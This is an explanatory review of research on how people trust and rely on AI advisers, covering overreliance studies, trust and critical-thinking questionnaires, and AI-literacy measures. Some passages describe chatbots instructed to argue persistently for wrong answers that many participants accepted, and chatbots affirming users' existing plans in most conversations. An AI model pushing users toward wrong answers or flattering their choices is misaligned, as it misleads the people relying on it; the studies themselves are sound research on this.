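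The doctors overrelied on the AI more when they trusted it more. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. But they also rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Higher trust thus went with more mistakes of one kind and fewer of the other, so a high trust score doesn't show whether people use AI well or badly.

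The researchers also tried to reduce overreliance when trust was high. When a participant rated their trust above 8, the assistant gave reasons why its recommendation might be wrong. Overreliance was 10% to 23% lower than among equally trusting people who didn't see these reasons. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance. People with similarly high trust ratings could therefore behave differently depending on what appeared on the screen.

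Srinivasan and Thomason found that trust ratings gave some indication of behaviour. They also tried the reverse, estimating people's trust from records of their interactions with the assistant, but none of their methods could accurately identify moments of low or high trust.

### A trust score for each person

To estimate how well trust scores predict individual behaviour, researchers need a trust score and a measure of reliance for each person. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had both for 208 people. Each participant judged eight claims, such as that a satanic-themed hotel was opening in Texas. An AI system gave a verdict on each claim, and four of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could read the evidence behind a verdict before choosing to use the verdict or do more research.

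Participants used 73% of the system's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, then rated their trust in the system. Trust correlated at .425 with how often they had used the verdicts, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in reliance. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 64 in 100 people with above-average trust would also be above average in reliance, compared with 50 in 100 if the two were unrelated.

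This correlation covers right and wrong verdicts together, so it measures how trust relates to reliance in general, not to overreliance. The timing of the questionnaire also makes it hard to tell whether trust influenced reliance or the reverse. People who trusted the system may have used more of its verdicts, but people who noticed its errors may have used fewer and then reported less trust.

The figure of .425 is also hard to reconcile with the other published results. Warren and colleagues showed three groups of participants different kinds of explanation and reported a negative correlation between trust and reliance in every group (−.35, −.17 and −.35). Three negative correlations can combine into a positive one if the groups differ greatly in their average trust and reliance, but the researchers found no significant differences between the groups in either. The minus signs may be a mistake,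 but even without them, .425 would be higher than the correlation in any group. Until the researchers clarify this, the 18% is best treated as a rough estimate.

Sun's later doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the study but interprets the trust questionnaire as "essentially measuring subjective reliance". Either name is defensible, because the questionnaire asked about both people's beliefs about the system and their intention to depend on it. But a reader who knew only the names might think that two studies had found the same correlation, one for trust and one for self-reported reliance.

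### Asking people how they used the advice

Researchers can also ask participants directly about their use of the AI. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues did this in experiments with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, which sometimes suggested the wrong one. The researchers also asked them to choose among four descriptions of their strategy, from not using the AI to always taking its suggestion.

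This question is simpler than a trust ladder because it concerns only behaviour, and it should be easy to test. A participant who chose "always" should have accepted every wrong suggestion, and people who reported using the AI less should have accepted fewer. Vasconcelos and colleagues recorded the decisions needed for this test, but in their summary of the experiments they don't compare them with the descriptions participants chose. They base their conclusions about overreliance on the decisions alone.

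Those decisions show that how closely people check advice depends on the effort and reward involved. In difficult mazes, participants overrelied less when the AI explained its suggestion, because checking the explanation was easier than solving the maze. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference. Participants also overrelied less when a right answer earned them more money. A trust questionnaire would miss such a change if people had more reason to check the AI but their opinion of it stayed the same.

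In an earlier experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, such as having them wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance, but participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company choosing between the designs by trust score would have picked one that led to more mistakes.

### Following an assistant rated unreliable

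Chatbot users can ask questions and argue back, which might help them notice bad advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the participant's group, the chatbot was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

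In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. Those whose chatbot had been wrong four times in a row later rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average. Yet 61% of them had let it change their mind in the fifth conversation. This group had fewer than 40 people, so the true share could plausibly be between about 45% and 77%.

One reason may be that the fifth question was the one each participant had been least sure about. People who are guessing have little to lose by following a poor adviser, although if the adviser was always wrong and there were only two options, they would have done better to choose the other answer. The timing of the ratings may also have widened the gap. Participants rated the chatbot after learning whether its fifth answer was right, and for about half of them it was wrong. Some may have trusted it more when they decided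 whether to follow its advice than when they rated it.

The third experiment measured overreliance more directly. The final question was one that participants had answered correctly and confidently, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer.

| Chatbot's first four answers | Accepted the wrong answer, with feedback | Accepted the wrong answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
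| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to reject the bad chatbot, but they also became very willing to accept wrong answers from the good one. Without feedback, they followed the bad chatbot ten points more often than the good one, though this difference could be due to chance. They still rated the bad chatbot as less persuasive and more deceptive, so they had noticed something wrong but didn't act on it. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to reject a particular claim, but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

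In general, though, people gave higher ratings to the advisers they relied on more. In the fourth experiment, which also included human advisers, participants rated chatbots as more reliable than the human advisers and agreed with the chatbots more often (83% against 65%).

In the first three experiments, participants also completed a questionnaire on how easily others persuade them. Those who scored one standard deviation higher were only 3.9 percentage points more likely to be persuaded by the chatbot. People who rated themselves as experts in a subject gave more accurate initial answers, but they were no better at resisting the chatbot.

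### When more trust leaves decisions unchanged

Trusting an adviser more may not change what people do if the advice is the same. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision, so the choice involved real money. Before deciding, some participants discussed the choice with a chatbot, some discussed it with a person, and some received no advice.

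Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human advisers by almost one standard deviation (d = 0.92), and as more rational and convincing. But they pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a human adviser and £30.40 without advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Trust had no apparent effect on behaviour, but an effect would have been hard to detect because chatbots and human advisers gave similar advice. When they suggested a sum, the averages were £36.70 for chatbots and £35.90 for people, so trusting one adviser more would make little difference to the amount given. Chatbots also affirmed what people already planned in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Someone who plans to give £30 and is told that this is a fine amount can trust the advice completely without changing their plan.

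Maier and colleagues showed that people can prefer one adviser to another without making different decisions. A stronger test of whether trust affects reliance would have the adviser tell a random half of participants to donate £10 and the rest to donate £80. If it does, the most trusting people should move furthest towards the sum suggested to them. This test still would not measure overreliance, because there is no correct amount to give to charity.

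### Two ways to interpret the gap

One interpretation of these results is that trust questionnaires fail to predict behaviour. A score that accounts for 18% of the variation in reliance predicts it only weakly, and it may be even worse at predicting overreliance, such as acting on a chatbot's wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis similarly write that recent evidence suggests trust measurements "do not inform users' appropriate reliance on AI systems".

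The behavioural measures are imperfect too. Warren and colleagues calculated each person's reliance from only eight choices, some of which would change by chance if the person took the test again. If the trust scale had a reliability of .9 and the eight-choice measure a reliability of .5, a correlation of .425 would correspond to about .63 between perfect measures (.425 divided by the square root of .9 × .5). Researchers could reduce this problem by recording more decisions from each person.

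The other interpretation is that trust and reliance are different and need separate measures. In their paper on explainable AI, Scharowski and colleagues warn that researchers who measure only one may wrongly infer the other. On this view, a participant who rates her trust in a chatbot 2 out of 7 but follows its advice may still have answered the survey truthfully. She may think poorly of the chatbot but have no idea of the right answer herself.

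This interpretation fits the experiments better. Money, explanations and forced pauses all changed how often people accepted wrong advice, and each could have done so without changing their opinion of the AI. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, ratings sometimes reflected the quality of the advice when behaviour didn't. A trust scale can therefore measure people's opinions of an AI system well even if it doesn't accurately measure how they use it.

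Researchers could use this interpretation to excuse any failed prediction. To avoid this, they can say in advance when trust should matter. For example, it should have more influence when people are unsure of the answer and can't easily check it than when they have a calculator. If trust scores predicted behaviour no better in the first situation than in the second, researchers would have good reason to doubt the theory behind them.

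### How far the experiments resemble ordinary chatbot use

Most of these experiments are much simpler than a normal conversation with a chatbot. The researchers choose the questions, the AI gives advice whether or not participants want it, and participants accept or reject a single answer. In 20 of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people saw the advice only after making their own decision. Chatbot users often ask before they have an answer in mind, so researchers have no initial answer from which to calculate a switch rate or a weight of advice.

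The advice in experiments may also be unusually bad. Half the AI's verdicts were wrong in the study by Warren and colleagues, and some participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues used a chatbot that was wrong every time. People who see so many errors may become more careful than they would be outside an experiment. Jones and colleagues also told their chatbot which answer to defend. A chatbot that makes a mistake by accident may defend it less persistently, or may give no sign that the point is in dispute.

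Checking an AI's answer can also be easier in an experiment than in everyday use. Warren and colleagues placed the evidence next to the AI's verdict, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. They report that in earlier experiments that offered links to outside websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, told participants not to look anything up, which chatbot users are free to do.

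Feedback is probably the most important difference. Srinivasan and Thomason told participants the correct answer after every problem, so trust ratings could follow the AI's performance closely. Someone who asks a chatbot which sofa fabric lasts longest may not find out for ten years whether the answer was right. Jones and colleagues' results without feedback are probably a better guide to such cases, although those participants were American undergraduates who had only five short conversations with the chatbot and earned nothing extra for right answers.

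Some features of the experiments are more realistic. Maier and colleagues let people talk freely with a current chatbot about a decision with real consequences. Srinivasan and Thomason recruited doctors to make diagnoses, and obtained similar results when they repeated some of their tests with a real language model. But even these participants made one decision at a time. A couple who ask a chatbot to plan a week in Portugal receive dozens of claims about trains, prices and opening hours. They may follow some, change others and forget the rest, and no one will score the result.

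## A questionnaire on checking, tested with a fact-checking task

A questionnaire that asks people how they check AI output might predict their behaviour better than one that asks how much they trust it. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) developed one such questionnaire, the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, through six studies with 1,365 participants. In the last study, they compared people's scores with how well they told true statements from false ones. The journal version (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) gives the total as 1,341, apparently leaving out 24 students who only helped sort the draft items.

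### The thirteen items

Respondents think about how they usually use AI tools and rate 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five statements are about verification, such as "I often check AI content to make sure it is correct and clear". Four are about motivation to understand how AI produces its answers, and four are about reflection on AI's effects on ethics, society and the environment.

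Lau and colleagues average the answers within each part and then average the three results, so verification makes up only a third of the total score. Someone who averages 2 on verification and 5 on both motivation and reflection scores 4, while someone who averages 5 on verification and 3 on the other two parts scores 3.7, despite reporting far more checking. They include the other parts because they define critical thinking more broadly than checking, and because people who know where AI tends to fail can better choose what to check.

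Not all of the verification items describe behaviour. One of them, "I think it is important to check the accuracy of the AI information", is an opinion that a person can hold without ever checking anything. Another is the statement that the respondent "sometimes" checks other sources, which is true of people who check once a month and people who check every day.

Answers to the items were consistent with each other, with an alpha of .88 in one sample and .92 in another. When students and other young adults in Singapore filled in the scale twice, their scores correlated at .70 after one week and .65 after two weeks. This is moderate stability by the thresholds Lau and colleagues cite, though they call it good.

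In their first comparison of the scale with a performance test, Lau and colleagues gave 376 people four trick questions, such as how many cubic feet of dirt are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long (none, because it is a hole). Scale scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the results, and high scorers did slightly worse, if anything. The same people's scale scores correlated at about .70 with their scores on another critical thinking questionnaire. Lau and colleagues argue that trick questions depend on numeracy and that many online participants have seen them before, so they designed a test for Study 6 that was closer to the scale's content.

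### Twelve statements in a chatbot window

In Study 6, 191 adults recruited through Prolific judged 12 statements in a chatbot window. They clicked a button to make the chatbot produce each statement, but the researchers had fixed the statements in advance. Six were true, such as that Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web in 1989, and six were false, such as that George Mallory reached the top of Mount Everest in 1922.

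Half of the true statements and half of the false ones came with a working link to a relevant page. Of the other six statements, two had a link to an irrelevant page, two had a broken link and two had no link. The researchers randomized which statement had which kind of link, so that an easy statement wouldn't always come with good evidence.

Participants marked each statement as correct, incorrect or unsure, and "unsure" earned no credit. The chatbot didn't tell them whether they were right. According to the instructions, they could open the links but did not need search engines or other AI tools.

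Participants then chose one of five descriptions of their behaviour, from "I did not verify any statements" to "I verified all statements", and ticked the methods they had used, such as opening the links or searching online. Next, they spent five minutes writing about the effects of AI and rated how deeply they had reflected. An AI model also rated the depth of reflection in their texts. Finally, participants filled in the 13-item scale.

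| Outcome | Source of the measure | Difference for each extra point on the scale | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many statements they verified (0 to 4) | Participant's report | 0.28 higher | 2% |
| Number of checking methods (0 to 4) | Participant's report | 0.15 higher | 3% |
| Statements judged correctly | Scored answers | 6.9 percentage points higher | 6% |
| Depth of reflection (0 to 100) | Participant's rating | 7.3 points higher | 9% |
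| Depth of reflection (0 to 4) | AI model's rating | 0.21 higher | 3% |

These associations are weak. People who scored one point higher on the scale, the difference between answering "agree" and "neither agree nor disagree" throughout, got less than one extra answer right out of 12. The 6% corresponds to a correlation of about .25. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58 in 100 people with above-average scores would also be above average in accuracy, compared with 50 by chance. For reported checking, the figure is about 55 in 100, and the underlying correlation could plausibly be close to zero.

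A weak association can still matter when researchers compare large groups, such as students who have and haven't taken a course on AI, but it is a poor basis for decisions about individuals. Lau and colleagues suggest that teachers could use the scale to identify students who need help with verifying AI output. With associations this weak, teachers would miss many careless students and wrongly flag many careful ones.

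### What accuracy can show about checking

Nobody recorded whether participants opened a link or searched for anything. Both measures of checking are self-reports, so the 2% and 3% come from comparing what people said about their habits with what they said about the previous few minutes. The question about those minutes is also vague, because someone who clicked a broken link might or might not count that statement as verified.

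The researchers observed only people's verdicts and measured their fact-checking performance only by accuracy. According to Verí, the task links scores to "actual fact-checking behavior", but a person can reach the right verdict without checking. Anyone who knows that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay were the first to climb Everest, in 1953, can reject the statement about Mallory. Ten participants wrote that they had used their memory or other prior knowledge. Lau and colleagues didn't count this as verification, but it still raises accuracy. They acknowledge that they didn't measure what participants already knew.

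Guessing could also raise accuracy. Suppose two people each know the answer to six of the 12 statements. One marks the other six "unsure" and scores 50%. The other guesses, gets about three right and scores about 75%. If people who are more willing to guess are also more likely to agree that they check AI content, the scale would be related to accuracy even if nobody had checked anything.

Total questionnaire scores accounted for 8% of the variation in accuracy when a statement had no relevant link, but only about 1%, which could be due to chance, when it had one. Lau and colleagues conclude that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere, even though the instructions said they didn't have to. But knowledge and guessing would produce the same pattern, because they also make the most difference when there is no evidence to read.

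One result fits checking better. When there was a relevant link, the verification items alone accounted for 3% of the variation in accuracy, more than chance would usually produce. But this was one of several exploratory comparisons, some of which will look convincing by luck.

Questionnaire scores correlated less with reported checking (about .15) than with accuracy. If high scorers were more accurate only because they checked more, the correlation with checking should have been the higher of the two. The single rough question about checking may have hidden a stronger relation with actual checking, but the difference would also be expected if some high scorers knew more.

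### The order of the tasks and the wish to look good

Leaving the scale until last made sense because participants who had just rated five statements about verification would have guessed what the study was about and probably checked more than usual.

But completing the questionnaire after the task may have influenced people's answers. A woman who has just reported that she verified every statement will find it easier to agree that she often checks AI content. Similarly, people rated whether they think about AI and society after spending five minutes writing about it. This could inflate the associations between questionnaire scores and both reported checking and reflection. The association with accuracy should be less affected because participants never learned their results, though those who recognised many of the statements may have felt competent and rated their habits accordingly. Lau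 and colleagues write that scores "predicted" these outcomes, but this is true only in the statistical sense, since the scores were collected afterwards.

Lau and colleagues answer the objection that people exaggerate how careful they are by reporting that scores barely correlate with social desirability (r = .01). They measured social desirability with 13 true-or-false statements, such as one about always being a good listener. People who claim many such virtues are probably presenting themselves too favourably, and they did not score higher on the scale.

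This is useful evidence against a general habit of self-flattery, but it comes from Study 4, which had 290 different participants and no fact-checking task. Someone who admits to being a poor listener may still want to seem careful with AI, especially after a task about false statements. The result also doesn't rule out honest mistakes. People who remember the three times they caught a chatbot inventing a reference, but forget the hundred answers they used without checking, will sincerely agree that they often check.

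### Self-rated and tested knowledge of AI

Honest mistakes of this kind may explain why people's ratings of their own AI literacy match their test results so poorly. Verí calculated an average correlation of .055 from three studies, with a confidence interval of −.047 to .156. Even at the top of that interval, self-ratings would account for only about 2% of the variation in test scores.

The tests themselves seem to measure something consistent. One of the three studies, *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2025), gave 514 German-speaking adults a 51-question test. According to Verí, its scores correlated at .58 with another test of AI knowledge but at only .04 with self-ratings. Markus and colleagues distinguish what people know from what they think they know. Earlier researchers called the latter a "feeling of knowing".

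However, the average depends heavily on the largest study, which has 77% of the weight. The three correlations were .21 among 120 people, .04 among the 514 and .05 among 2,131. The largest study's published figures are inconsistent. It reports a p-value of .11, but a correlation of .05 among 2,131 people should give about .02. A p-value of .11 would fit a sample of about 1,000, so perhaps only some participants answered both questionnaires. Without this study, the average rises to .107, with an interval from −.75 to .83, which excludes only very strong correlations. All three studies also come from one research programme.

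Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found broadly similar results in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, which compared four parts of a self-rating with three parts of a test among 288 teachers. The 12 correlations ranged from .07 to .24. Some teachers overestimated themselves, some underestimated themselves and others were about right. When Verí added an average of these correlations, the overall figure was .079, with an interval from −.025 to .181.

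These figures don't apply directly to the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, which mostly asks about habits and interests. People may describe their habits more accurately than they judge their knowledge. The scale's correlation of .25 with accuracy is higher than Verí's average, but it comes from a single study, and the two figures are based on different comparisons.

### Recording the checks

Researchers would have to record what people do to find out whether high scorers check more. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) show how to do this in *The Decision to Verify*. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answers, three of which were wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages they opened. Participants knew about the recording and could delete addresses from it.

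Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 opened none. Only 1% of the ordinary web addresses came from the chatbot, so recording only clicks on its links would have missed nearly all of this checking. Ouyang and Narechania (2026) made this narrower kind of record in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, which asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of each system's references.

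Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open ordinary websites. Pyae had found almost no relation between trust and self-reported double-checking. Recorded behaviour may therefore show a link that self-reports don't show, although the two studies also differed in their tasks and analysis. People who rated their own knowledge of chatbots higher were not clearly more or less likely to open other pages, but they answered more questions correctly when the chatbot was wrong.

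Opening a larger number of ordinary websites wasn't associated with more correct answers. Yazan and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions on which websites conflict or give only part of the answer, so people could easily check and still be wrong. A study of checking therefore needs to measure both how often people check and whether they catch errors.

A proper test of the 13-item scale could combine these methods. Participants would fill in the scale two or three weeks before the task, among questionnaires on other subjects, so that the scale and the task would not influence each other. They would also take a short test on the topics of the claims, mixed with other topics to avoid revealing what the task was about. In the task, they would judge a chatbot's claims, half of them false, and could search anywhere. A browser extension would record clicks, searches and visits to other chatbots.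 Afterwards, participants would report how many claims they had checked, and the researchers could compare each report with the record. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .15, the study would need about 350 people, almost twice as many as Study 6.

The scale would be a reasonable measure of checking if high scorers opened more sources and rejected more false claims on topics they had known nothing about. If they reported more checks but the records showed no difference, the scale would mainly measure how careful people believe they are. If they were more accurate without opening more pages, the earlier test would show whether this was because they already knew more of the answers.
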